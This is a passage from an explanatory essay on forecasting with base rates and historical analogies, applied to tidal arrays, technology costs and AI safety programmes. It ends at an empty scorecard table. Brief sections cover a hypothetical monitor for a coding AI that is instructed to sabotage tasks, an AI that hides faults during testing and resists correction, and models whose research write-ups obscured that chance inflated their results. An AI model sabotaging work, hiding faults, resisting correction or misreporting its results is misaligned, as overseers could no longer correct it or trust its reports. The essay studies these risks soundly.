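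The institute's panel also forecasts smaller events with observable outcomes, such as financial losses from cybercrime. A good record on these would be a reason to trust a forecaster about the next few years of AI, but a much weaker reason to trust them about extinction, because accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no relation to beliefs about long-term risk.

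## Where analogies fail for novel technologies

A scorecard that did well on past programmes can still mislead about a new one that doesn't resemble them. There may be too few past cases, or their outcomes may have had causes that the new programme lacks. The new programme's ratings may fall outside the range of past ratings, or the rules may change before the programme ends. The outcome the forecaster fears may also never have happened before.

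### Too few cases

Suppose the harbour authority asks how likely it is that a loose turbine will close the shipping lane. The forecaster finds 12 comparable arrays that each ran for eight years, and none of them lost a turbine. The observed frequency is zero, but it would be rash to forecast a zero chance. Laplace's rule of succession is a common way to avoid this:

chance of disaster = (disasters + 1) ÷ (cases + 2) = 1/14, or about 7%

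The rule adds two imaginary cases, one with a disaster and one without, which amounts to assuming that every disaster rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before she saw any evidence. That is pessimistic for a rare accident, since the rule gives a 50% chance of disaster when there are no cases. The 7% therefore depends on this assumption as well as on the record.

An upper bound doesn't need this assumption. The forecaster looks for the risk p at which 12 clean cases in a row would have only a 5% chance:

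(1 − p)^12 = 0.05, so p = 22%

The record is therefore good evidence against a risk of 30%, but it is compatible with anything from almost zero to about 20%.

| Cases without a disaster | Laplace's rule | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 53% |
| 12 | 7% | 22% |
| 40 | 2.4% | 7% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 1% |

If the ministry refuses any programme with more than a 2% chance of closing the lane, the forecaster would need about 150 cases without a closure to bring the upper bound on that chance below 2%.

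These figures assume that the cases are independent. If the 12 arrays use only four designs, and arrays of the same design succeed or fail together, she effectively has four cases and should use the first row of the table. Dependence is usually partial, so the right answer lies between the rows for 4 and 12. To test for dependence, she can group the arrays by designer, supplier and type of seabed, then repeat the calculation with each group as one case. If that changes the decision, the record has too few independent cases to settle it.

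### A different cause

An analogy is useful when the causes of the old outcome are also at work in the new case. Nuclear power and solar panels were both new ways to generate electricity in the late 1950s, but the cost of one would have been a poor guide to the cost of the other. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells had their first practical use in 1958, powering a satellite. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) shows that the price of solar modules had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 by 2013, while American nuclear electricity had become two or three times as expensive. One likely reason is that factories make solar modules by the million and can keep refining the process, whereas each nuclear plant is a large construction project.

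A forecaster can test an analogy by listing the steps that led to the old outcome and checking whether each one applies to the new programme. If offshore wind became cheaper because manufacturers built thousands of turbines, a single tidal array won't get the same benefit, however similar the machines look. The forecaster can also look for a past case that had the same resemblance but lacked the cause, and see whether it ended differently.

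Sometimes theory is a better guide than any past case. Nobody could have predicted the power of an atomic bomb from the gradual improvement of chemical explosives. But after scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, they could calculate from atomic masses that a kilogram of uranium could release millions of times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT.

### Ratings outside the past range

A formula fitted to past cases will produce a forecast for any ratings, however extreme. King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, give the example of a model in which each extra year of education adds $1,000 to a person's annual income, which implies that 50 extra years would add $50,000. They also fitted a straight line and a curve to the same invented data, and the two agreed closely within the range of the data but diverged enormously outside it. The usual margins of error don't reflect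 this divergence, because they are calculated as if the chosen formula were right.

King and Zeng test whether the new case lies inside the "convex hull" of the past ones. For a single factor, the hull is the range between the lowest and highest past values. For two factors, it is like the area inside a rubber band stretched around nails in a board, where each nail is a past programme. Forecasting the outcome of a new programme outside the band requires extrapolation. The test also works with more factors, and software can do the geometry.

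Suppose the forecaster's 40 past programmes all fit inside a triangle whose corners are the three programmes below. The tidal array has a budget of $400 million, and 65% of its components are untried.

| Past programme | Budget | Untried components | Distance from the tidal array |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave-power farm | $100 million | 70% | 0.21 |
| Solar plant | $100 million | 10% | 0.63 |
| Offshore wind farm | $1,000 million | 10% | 0.79 |

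Both of the array's figures are within the past range, but their combination is not, because at a budget of $400 million the rubber band reaches only 50% untried components. The last column shows how far away each programme is, calculated by dividing the gap on each factor by that factor's range and averaging the results. For the wave-power farm, this is (300/900 + 5/60)/2 = 0.21, or about a fifth of the way across the data.

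King and Zeng got sensible results when they applied the hull test to data on countries. A return to autocracy in Poland in 1990 fell inside the hull, and an autocratic Canada in 1996 fell outside it. But only 28% of 5,814 imagined switches between full democracy and autocracy fell inside. King and Zeng concluded that many studies of democracy's effects rest more on the choice of formula than on evidence.

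The hull test is useless when there are more factors than cases, because a new case will almost never fall inside the hull (*Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, 2020). The hull can also contain large empty areas (*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, 2022), so a programme may be inside it and still be far from every past case. The distance measure helps with this second problem.

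The forecaster should apply both checks to the original measurements rather than to her ratings. On a scale of -1, 0 and +1, an array with 65% untried components and one with 100% both get -1, so the ratings would not show that nobody has tried anything like the second.

### Rules that change during the programme

A programme can start well within the range of past cases and still face different rules before it ends. Some American nuclear plants were under construction in 1979 when the accident at Three Mile Island led regulators to demand expensive changes. According to research that Farmer and Lafond cite, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. New safety rules probably explain part of this, but forecasts that stay too low for decades also suggest that forecasters were not learning from their errors or had an interest in low figures.

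A forecaster can test whether older cases are still relevant by comparing forecasts made from recent cases only with forecasts made from all the cases. If the underlying process has been stable, using more history should help. Farmer and Lafond tried this with technology costs, and their errors shrank as they increased the history from 4 years to 16, much as they would expect from a stable process. If recent cases alone give better forecasts, the older ones probably reflect conditions that no longer hold. The same comparison can show a forecaster that her weights are out of date, although with 40 programmes she would detect only a large change.

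The test can't detect changes that haven't happened yet. For those, she can list the elections, laws and subsidy decisions due within the eight years and make a separate forecast for each important possible outcome.

### Outcomes with no precedent

The worst outcomes raise a problem that more cases would not solve, because someone has to survive to keep the records.

If 1,000 planets each carry out 12 dangerous experiments, and each experiment has a 20% chance of killing everyone on the planet, about 69 planets survive all 12. If the chance is 0.1%, about 988 survive. Every surviving planet's records show 12 experiments and no extinctions, whatever the risk was, because a survivor can't have its own extinction on record.

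Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, and they disagree about what survivors can infer from a clean record. Some argue that survival is still evidence of low risk, because a planet is more likely to survive if the risk is low. Others argue that the survivors could not have observed anything else, so their record is uninformative. If the second view is right, survivors can't use Laplace's rule, which needs a record that could have contained a disaster.

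A forecaster can test a historical record for survivorship bias by asking whether the record would still exist, and still include the case, if the outcome being forecast had occurred. A trade association's list of current members might fail this test, because an accident bad enough to close a shipping lane could also have bankrupted the company involved and so removed it from the list.

Smaller accidents and near misses are more informative, because people survive to record them. Suppose moorings fail at 10% of arrays, and engineers judge that one such failure in 20 would set a turbine adrift. The chance of a loose turbine at any one array is then 0.5%. The forecaster should report with this result that the 10% comes from records and the one in 20 from judgement.

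### Analogies chosen for their conclusion

Even accurate cases can mislead if someone picked them because they support a conclusion. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), warn against relying on experts who confidently say that a technology is impossible or far away. They use the same three stories:

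- In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of useful atomic energy. Leo Szilard reportedly thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.
- In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". In 1942 he oversaw the first one.
- In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that people would not fly for fifty years. He and his brother flew two years later.

Critics, drawing partly on Ord's own footnotes, have replied that these cases are less clear-cut than they seem. Rutherford's remarks helped to prompt Szilard's idea, so the forecast contributed to its own failure, and Rutherford may have been deliberately playing down the possibility. Fermi, when asked, said that by "remote" he meant 10%, and events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Wright made his remark in private, and the evidence for it is his own recollection in 1908.

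These replies only partly succeed. If dismissing an invention can provoke someone into making it, technology is even harder to forecast. And few people who hear an expert say "remote possibility" will think of 10%, so Fermi's words were misleading even if his estimate was reasonable.

Selection is a bigger problem. If experts had made 1,000 such denials and been right about 99% of them, there would still be ten failures to quote. The stories show that a confident denial can be wrong, which is a large part of what Ord and Yudkowsky want to establish, but they can't show how often experts are wrong.

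A list that someone compiled for another purpose would be better evidence. Suppose a historian's list of the 100 most important inventions includes the aeroplane and the nuclear reactor, and both surprised nearly all the experts. Then the share of surprises is at least 2%, and a researcher could find the exact share by checking the other 98.

The inventors of structured analogies used past cases to argue against alarm. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green, 2011) describes a search for past situations that resembled warnings about climate change. Each had to involve forecasts that people's effects on the environment would cause a human catastrophe. The forecasts also had to have backing from experts, politicians and the media, and to come with calls for strong action. Of 71 suggestions, 26 met the criteria. By Green's account, none of the 26 forecasts was accurate, and governments acted in 23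 cases and did harm in 20. He predicted that the alarm over global warming would do harm too.

*Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, testimony to the US Congress by Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011), gives the full list. It includes asbestos and lung disease, lead in petrol, acid rain, second-hand tobacco smoke, and damage to the ozone layer from chemicals called CFCs. These were real hazards, but the testimony treats all five forecasts as wrong.

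If none of 26 independent cases had an accurate alarm, the 95% upper bound on the share of accurate alarms would be 11%. Correcting those five codings alone raises the observed share to 19%, above that bound. Coding errors can therefore matter more than the small number of cases.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who had done research on radon, found similar problems. In his 2013 blog post *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, he noted that Green and Armstrong coded the radon forecast as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon in homes saves lives. Most experts think it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. He also objected to comparing global warming with limited risks such as radon and power lines. But he found the general approach appealing, and thought we could learn about large risks from small ones if the model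 made the extrapolation explicit.

Warnings that work are also hard to code. Governments phased out CFCs after scientists warned about them, and the phase-out prevented much of the predicted damage. Anyone who judges a warning only by whether the disaster happened will count a successful one as false.

As precautions, Green and Armstrong asked people who believed in the global warming alarm to suggest cases, published their materials and called the results preliminary. But they coded the cases themselves, and the same testimony calls the alarm "an anti-scientific political movement". Their original procedure called for a neutral description of the problem and for outside experts to judge the analogies.

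Past alarms may help to forecast how governments will react to a warning. They are much less useful for forecasting the climate, because whether people exaggerated the danger of salmonella in eggs does not affect how much heat carbon dioxide traps.

A forecaster can check whether she is choosing cases because they support the forecast she expects by asking someone who expects the opposite to compile a second list of cases under the same written criteria. People who don't know the purpose of the exercise can then code both lists. If the lists give different forecasts, she should report both.

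### Past disappointments in AI

People often argue that AI researchers promised too much in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, so today's promises will probably disappoint as well. Muehlhauser (2016) examined this history for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He found that excitement peaked between 1956 and 1973, when some leading researchers expected machines with human-level intelligence within a few decades.

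Some of the most quoted predictions about AI are less extreme in context, or are unreliably sourced. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs, including some manual work and work with customers. A 1970 magazine article quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50 years.

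The excitement of the 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that imitated specialists in narrow fields, so Muehlhauser concluded that it was not really a second failed forecast of human-level AI. That leaves roughly one wave of disappointment. After one failure in one case, Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance that the next wave will disappoint, compared with 50% after no cases. This history should have made people somewhat more cautious, but it was never strong evidence that the next wave would disappoint.

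Muehlhauser also looked at a collection of 65 published forecasts, but 46 of them came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists and one series of interviews. People in the same circle tend to share assumptions, so their forecasts are not independent and the sample is effectively smaller than 65.

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI methods of the time would not lead to human-level intelligence, and Muehlhauser judged his critique largely correct. Those methods relied on rules and search procedures that researchers wrote by hand, whereas today's leading systems learn from huge amounts of data. Dreyfus's reasons for expecting the old methods to fail therefore don't automatically apply to the new ones.

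Since then, expecting disappointment would have been a poor guide. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public did so by the most, and AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

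Other checks are more mixed. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts for several tests were close to the results, but forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a hacking test, by 20 percentage points. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable predictions was slower than in their own scenario, at about 65% of its pace. They revised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

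AI's recent successes don't justify replacing "AI always disappoints" with "AI always beats forecasts". These successes aren't independent either, because the same few advances improved results on many tests at once. The lesson also doesn't transfer easily to other technologies. In 2022, specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

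### Familiar parts, measured trends and ranges

Forecasters should not give up on analogies just because a technology is new. The usual alternative is unaided judgement, which did worse than structured analogies in Green and Armstrong's experiments and often relies on half-remembered cases anyway. Armstrong and colleagues complain that people too readily claim their situation is so new that they can learn nothing from the past. The criticism is fair, and anyone who makes this claim should be able to say which of the tests above the analogy fails.

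A new technology may have familiar parts. A tidal array may be the first of its design, for example, but companies have laid many undersea cables. Scoring the components separately makes sense if each has its own past cases and the forecaster understands how they fit together. In RAND's study of chemical plants, connecting proven steps in a new way did not measurably worsen the results, which gives this approach some support.

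Suppose past cases suggest these chances that each part of the array will work on time:

| Part | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Foundations | 95% |
| Cables | 90% |
| Permits | 90% |
| Turbines | 60% |

If the parts are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.60, or 46%. If problems tend to occur together, for example because one bad manager is in charge of everything, the chance is higher, up to 60%. If each problem tends to occur when the others don't, it could be as low as 35%. Better evidence about the turbines would help most, since they account for most of the risk.

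Splitting a forecast into parts can make it look more reliable than it is. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of human-level AI, known as Bio Anchors, combined estimates of how much computation such a system would need and how quickly that computation would become available. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of the premises held up well but the headline date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. Forecasts like this are very sensitive to growth rates. A millionfold increase in available computation takes about 20 years if computation doubles annually but only about 10 if it quadruples.

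If a technology already has a record of costs, the forecaster can extend the trend and use the errors of similar past forecasts to judge how far to trust the result. Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. From many past dates, they took the average annual change in the logarithm of cost over the previous five years and projected it forward. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which reached up to 20 years ahead, with real costs.

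In their basic model, the average squared error grows in proportion to:

t + t²/m

Here t is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term reflects random shocks that accumulate, and the second reflects uncertainty about the trend. With m = 5, the typical error ten years ahead is five times the error one year ahead. The actual squared errors were about twice what this basic model predicts because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond adjusted the model to allow for this.

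A published forecast for solar modules started from a price of $0.82 per watt in 2013. Its figures imply a middle forecast of about $0.15 for 2030, in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.13. It put the probability that the price would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. The range is very wide, but it is based on the size of past errors in such forecasts.

The forecast range from Farmer and Lafond's method is probably too narrow for a technology that may not improve at all. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, whose costs had not clearly fallen. They decided which to drop using the complete records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The method also needs several years of cost data, so it can't be used for the first array of its kind, though it might help forecast the price of the array's cables.

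When the forecaster has neither familiar parts nor a trend to work from, she should give a range and explain why she can't narrow it. For the loose turbine, she might tell the harbour authority that the risk could be anywhere from 1% to 20%. That can be enough for a decision. If the accident would cost $1 billion and a $2 million backup mooring would prevent it, the mooring is worth buying even at a 1% risk, because the expected loss is $10 million. If the mooring costs $50 million, it is worth buying only if the risk is above 5%, and 12 clean cases cannot show whether it is.

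## Scoring AI safety efforts

Nobody can score a forecast that "AI safety will succeed", because it specifies neither a result nor a date. One company could build an excellent safety tool while another's AI causes a disaster, or the tool could fail without a disaster following. A scorecard needs a named programme with a measurable target and a deadline.

Many AI safety programmes do alignment research, which means trying to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and checking that they do. Suppose an AI company gives a team $60 million and three years to build software that monitors the company's coding AI for sabotage. At the end, an outside team instructs the AI to attempt sabotage in 200 tasks and to work honestly in 10,000 others. The programme succeeds if the software catches at least 190 of the 200 attempts and wrongly flags at most 100 of the honest tasks.

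The definition also has to specify which AI model the outside team will use. A monitor that works on the model available when the programme began may fail on the one available three years later, so the company specifies the most capable model it has on the test date. A monitor with a true catch rate of exactly 95% would reach 190 catches only slightly more than half the time, so the monitor's developers have to aim for a rate above 95%.

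No one seems to have checked the weights or probabilities in a scorecard for AI safety programmes against the outcomes of past programmes. The nearest equivalents to a validated scorecard are lists of factors. Convergence Analysis, a research group, describes one by Kilian and colleagues with 14 factors, such as how quickly AI improves and how well companies coordinate on safety. The possible values of these factors combine into more than 15 million scenarios, which Kilian and colleagues reduced to four with the help of a survey of experts. Another list, by Clarke and colleagues, has 26 factors in a diagram that shows how each affects the chance of an existential catastrophe. Both lists are about the future of the whole world, so there is no set of past outcomes from which to estimate weights.

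### Olah's difficulty scale

Because AI safety has no past outcomes to draw on, some researchers have compared it with other hard problems. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a widely shared diagram of opinions about how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. Its scale runs from "trivial" to "impossible", with "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P versus NP" in between. Apollo was the American programme that landed people on the Moon. P versus NP is the open question in computer science of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

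An essay from early 2026 estimated the person-years of full-time work behind each mark on the scale. It puts steam-engine safety at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years between about 1700 and 1900, and Apollo at about 3.5 million, including the earlier rocketry that led to it. P versus NP has taken 3,000 to 6,000 person-years so far, and the essay's guess for the total needed to solve it is 6,000 to 60,000. That is about as much work as steam-engine safety, although P versus NP is two marks further along. Beyond Apollo, the scale therefore measures how much a problem depends on a fundamentally new idea rather than how much work it takes.

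The essay estimates that people have spent 3,600 to 27,000 person-years on AI safety since 2001. It then asks how far the older fields had got after the same amount of work:

| Person-years spent | Steam-engine safety | Rocketry |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | About 1870: safety valves and boiler inspections exist, but the theory of heat is unfinished | About 1945: V-2 missiles have hit London |
| 10,000 | 1880s: close to finished | About 1950: the US Army, Navy and Air Force have separate rocket programmes |
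| 27,000 | 1895 or later: finished or nearly so | About 1954: an American missile has flown 200 miles |

The author thinks AI safety is less complete than steam-engine safety was at the same stage, and more complete than rocketry was. He concludes that AI safety is probably harder than the steam engine and easier than Apollo, unless it needs a fundamentally new idea. He guesses that 10% to 20% of the work is done.

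### Testing the estimate

The total work implied by the essay is the work done divided by the share completed. If 3,600 person-years were 20% of the job, the whole job would take 18,000. If 27,000 were 10%, it would take 270,000. The lower total is within the range for steam-engine safety, and the higher one is about a thirteenth of Apollo. Placing AI safety between the two is therefore reasonable on the essay's own numbers, but it could also be no harder than steam-engine safety.

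The essay calls that possibility "a bit implausible", but at the low estimate of effort, 3,600 person-years, the two fields look almost the same. By that point, steam-engine safety had received 12% to 24% of its eventual total effort, and the guess for AI safety is 10% to 20%. After 27,000 person-years, the figure for steam-engine safety was at least 90%. The comparison therefore depends mostly on how much work people have already done on AI safety, which is one of the least certain figures in the essay.

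AI models produced the estimates of effort. For AI safety, ChatGPT gave 3,500 to 7,900 person-years when it worked mainly from a published count of full-time researchers, and 12,000 to 26,000 in one attempt after searching more widely. Claude also searched more widely, and its two ranges were 4,500 to 12,000 and 5,300 to 8,700. The author could find no clear reason for the difference and kept the lowest and highest figures, both from ChatGPT. Work on the theory of how AI systems learn adds a little to each end. Keeping the extremes is a sensible precaution, but the range isn't a margin of error, because all the estimates drew on the same count of researchers and could share its mistakes.

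The historical figures were checked less. The essay gives only one model's estimate for steam-engine safety and one for Apollo. The steam-engine estimate includes 500 to 1,500 boiler inspectors working for 45 years, which would be 22,500 to 67,500 person-years. Unless the model counted only part of the inspectors' time, their work alone could exceed the total for the whole field. The estimate also suggests that much of the work was routine inspection. The equivalent work for AI has hardly begun, so comparing research alone might give a different answer.

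For steam engines, the essay counts only people whose main job was safety, but for Apollo it counts all of rocketry because the safety work was hard to separate. Counting only the safety work in rocketry would bring Apollo closer to AI safety. Counting all AI research, as the essay does for rocketry, would greatly increase the effort already spent on AI. Either change could move AI safety along the scale without any new evidence about how hard it is.

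A reader objected that researchers in the 2020s achieve more in a year than their predecessors did, because they have better tools and share results faster. The author replied that his estimate of progress already allowed for this, since it came mainly from the last five years. That answers the objection for the work that remains, but not for the comparison with the nineteenth century, where a year of work in 1850 still counts the same as one in 2025.

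The guess of 10% to 20% is hard to check. It is based on a detailed survey of recent progress, but other researchers could survey the same work and disagree. Historians can add up the total for steam engines in hindsight and work out what share of it had occurred by 1870, but nobody can do that for an unfinished field, especially one that might turn out to have followed the wrong approach.

The chance that AI safety work succeeds depends on how quickly the field grows and when very capable AI arrives, as well as on how much effort the problem needs. If the field has used 10,000 person-years and is 10% to 20% done, another 40,000 to 90,000 remain. Finishing in ten years would take an average of 4,000 to 9,000 full-time people, and finishing in five would take twice as many. The author expects very capable AI in 5 to 20 years and thinks the field will very likely not finish in time. He proposes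 more than doubling its growth rate.

The steam engine and Apollo are also both successes, so they can't supply a base rate.

### When AI does the research

Person-years measure difficulty well only while people do the work. The essay mentions comparing two quantities, the determinant and the permanent, as one promising approach to P versus NP. Both are calculated from a square grid of numbers, and their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. Computers can find the determinant quickly, but nobody knew a quick way to find the permanent or could prove that there was none.

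On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that settle a precise version of this question, known as VP versus VNP. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded VP versus VNP as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

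The proofs also show why it is hard to judge what share of a problem is done. Mathematicians had developed Geometric Complexity Theory to directly target the permanent and the determinant, but neither proof uses it. Someone who measured progress by the years spent on that approach would have counted work that these proofs did not need.

P versus NP, the fourth mark on Olah's scale, is still open (Eurasia Review, *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*). But in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, posted a day after his first account, Aaronson (2026) writes that he feels for the first time that a proof is not far away. If he is right, solving it could take very little further human effort.

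Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers in 2009. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls an attempted solution in 2019 that turned out to be wrong. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof by a system running an unreleased Anthropic model. According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), the system had a complete proof during its third day of running. That figure leaves out the work of building the system and the decades of published mathematics the model had learned from. Still, a forecast based on how long the conjecture had gone unproved would have been far too pessimistic.

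AI has done much worse at research whose results are harder to check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked them to invent a better way to train AI models. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

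Both models reran nearly identical experiments, so chance variation made their methods look better, and their write-ups obscured this. Researchers had to check everything by hand. Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the original method during training and still did not fully match it. Owen and Bye also stress that progress has been exceptionally fast, so the 15% figure may soon be out of date.

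In a separate study, agents spent up to six days on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, and the original authors then reviewed the papers the agents wrote. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed direction. Each spent less than half of its AI model budget. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a small sample, but the study fits Epoch AI's result.

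The difference is probably in how easily results can be checked. A computer can check each step of a proof, so an AI can keep trying until it succeeds. No program can confirm that an AI which behaves well in tests will also behave well when it is more capable and can recognise a test. Alignment research includes some work that a computer can check, such as proofs and code, and a lot that it can't.

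Suppose a programme would take people 100 person-years: 30 on work that a computer can check, and 70 on choosing questions, designing experiments and judging the results. If AI does all of the checkable work, 70 person-years remain. If people then need 20 person-years to find misleading claims in the AI's reports, the total is 90, and AI has saved a tenth of the effort. If AI also halves the original 70, the total falls to 55. A forecaster should estimate the remaining human work separately for each kind of task, and update the estimates as models improve.

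This also weakens the essay's distinction between Apollo and P versus NP, which depends on the assumption that money can speed up an engineering project but does little for a problem that needs a new idea. The recent proofs suggest that spending on computing power can now produce some new ideas, at least when researchers can state exactly what would count as a solution, which they can't yet do for much of alignment.

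### Which past cases are relevant?

Estimates of effort do not provide a base rate, so a forecaster still has to choose a reference class. People who disagree about AI safety often disagree about this choice.

One view is that AI safety should be compared with aviation, nuclear power and other fields of safety engineering. Engineers in these fields added layers of protection, studied failures and fixed weak points until the technology was safe enough, and they rarely needed one great discovery. Researchers can do similar work on current AI systems by testing a model, finding a fault and training it again. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who gives a high estimate of the overall danger, has said that if removing easily detected bad behaviour were all that was needed, the problem would be near the easy end of Olah's scale of difficulty and developers would be able to solve it.

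Engineers learned much of what they know about safety from accidents. Boilers exploded and aircraft crashed for decades, and people survived to improve the next design. A reference class of past technologies also looks safer than it should if it includes only those still in use, because people abandoned some dangerous ones, such as hydrogen-filled passenger airships. Setting a deadline lowers the success rate further. Steam engines took about 200 years to become reasonably safe, so a forecaster who asks whether a technology became safe within twenty years would count them as a failure.

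Others think AI safety should be compared with problems that people have to solve at the first attempt. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle, drawing on decades of experience with steam pumps. Pumps don't need brakes, and Cugnot reportedly left them out and hit a wall. He could have added brakes afterwards. But if an AI is capable enough to hide its faults during testing and resist correction after release, its developers may be unable to fix even a fault that would otherwise have been easy to fix. The relevant class would then be first attempts that can't be repaired, such as early space probes, and its base rate of success would probably be much lower.

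AI developers can rehearse, because they build many weaker systems before a very powerful one. Apollo 11 similarly landed at the first attempt, but only after earlier missions had tested most of the steps, including a flight that came close to the lunar surface. How much rehearsal helps AI developers depends on whether safety methods that work on weaker systems also work on stronger ones. Industrial plants give a reason for caution, since RAND's study of pioneer plants found no link between the kind of pilot plant a company had built and how well the full-sized plant performed, although the data on this were incomplete.

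Researchers could study this disagreement directly by taking safety methods developed for one generation of AI models and counting how many still work, unchanged, on the next. If nearly all do, rehearsals are useful and the engineering class looks more suitable. If many fail, each new model is closer to a first attempt. The count would cover only jumps between existing models, so it would be weaker evidence about a much larger jump.

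Convergence Analysis argues that many questions about existential risk from AI have no clear reference class, because AI powerful enough to pose such a risk has never existed. The group also cites poor results from earlier AI forecasts, including a 2019 Metaculus tournament whose forecasts barely beat chance. It recommends scenario planning, which means assessing how a strategy would perform in several possible futures. For example, a planner could combine three levels of alignment difficulty with three dates for human-level AI and test a strategy against all nine combinations.

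This is a good argument against giving a base rate for humanity's survival. It is weaker when applied to the monitor, which is a software project with a budget, a deadline and a test, and many such projects have finished. Forecasters have also become better at questions about AI since 2019, though not at every kind. Scenario planning also requires probabilities eventually. As Convergence Analysis accepts, a strategy will usually work in some scenarios and fail in others, and the planner then has to decide which are more likely.

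A forecaster can use different reference classes for different questions. Past software and research projects are a reasonable basis for estimating whether the monitor will pass its test. First attempts are more relevant to whether it would stop a far more capable AI from causing harm. She has no class that could supply a base rate for whether humanity will survive, so she should report expert judgement there and label it as such.

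### Analogies for governing AI

Some safety programmes try to change rules rather than AI systems. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, provides analogies for these programmes by comparing AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It looks at whether people agreed on norms for each technology, whether governments could control physical assets, and how public and private bodies worked together.

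Vermeer does not choose a single best analogy, but matches each one to a kind of AI:

| If AI... | Possible model |
|---|---|
| poses serious, broad risks, needs large resources and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor | Nuclear technology |
| poses minimal risks | The Internet |
| poses great risks but is widely accessible | Genetic engineering |

He advises caution about copying how governments handled encryption. The table is useful because it lists the conditions under which each analogy holds. For instance, if developers could build dangerous AI cheaply on ordinary computers, the nuclear model would lose much of its appeal because inspectors would have little to monitor.

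The nuclear case also shows how much a verdict depends on the definition of success. In the 1960s President Kennedy suggested that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have acquired them, and South Africa later gave its weapons up. The effort to limit their spread succeeded compared with Kennedy's fear, but it failed several times if the aim was to stop any more countries from getting the bomb. Vermeer also notes that Atoms for Peace, an American initiative to share civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of weapons while creating important parts of today's controls.

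He chose the four technologies mainly because influential people already wanted to copy how governments had handled them. That makes them relevant to current debates, but they are neither a random sample nor a complete list, and four cases would be too few for a base rate anyway.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons and is harder to detect. Hatz replies that even a loose analogy can be valuable, because it can supply concepts, warnings and ambitious ideas. One of the warnings comes from the Baruch Plan, an American proposal in the 1940s to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. According to one of the works she reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the proposal because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve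 American dominance.

A forecaster could turn this into a factor for scoring a proposed AI treaty by asking whether the treaty would lock in one country's lead. The history is a reason to include the factor, and it suggests that a "yes" should count against the treaty. To estimate how much weight the factor deserves, she would need to look at many past treaty proposals, including forgotten ones.

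History can also help people plan without producing a forecast. RAND (2025) describes a workshop, held with the Long Run Institute, that combined history with backcasting, in which participants imagine a future they want and work out how the world could have reached it. The result is a possible path, with no estimate of how likely it is.

### An invented scorecard

The monitor programme can show how these choices affect a forecast. The whole example is invented, including the ratings. All factors count equally because there are no past cases from which to fit weights.

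| Factor | Rating |
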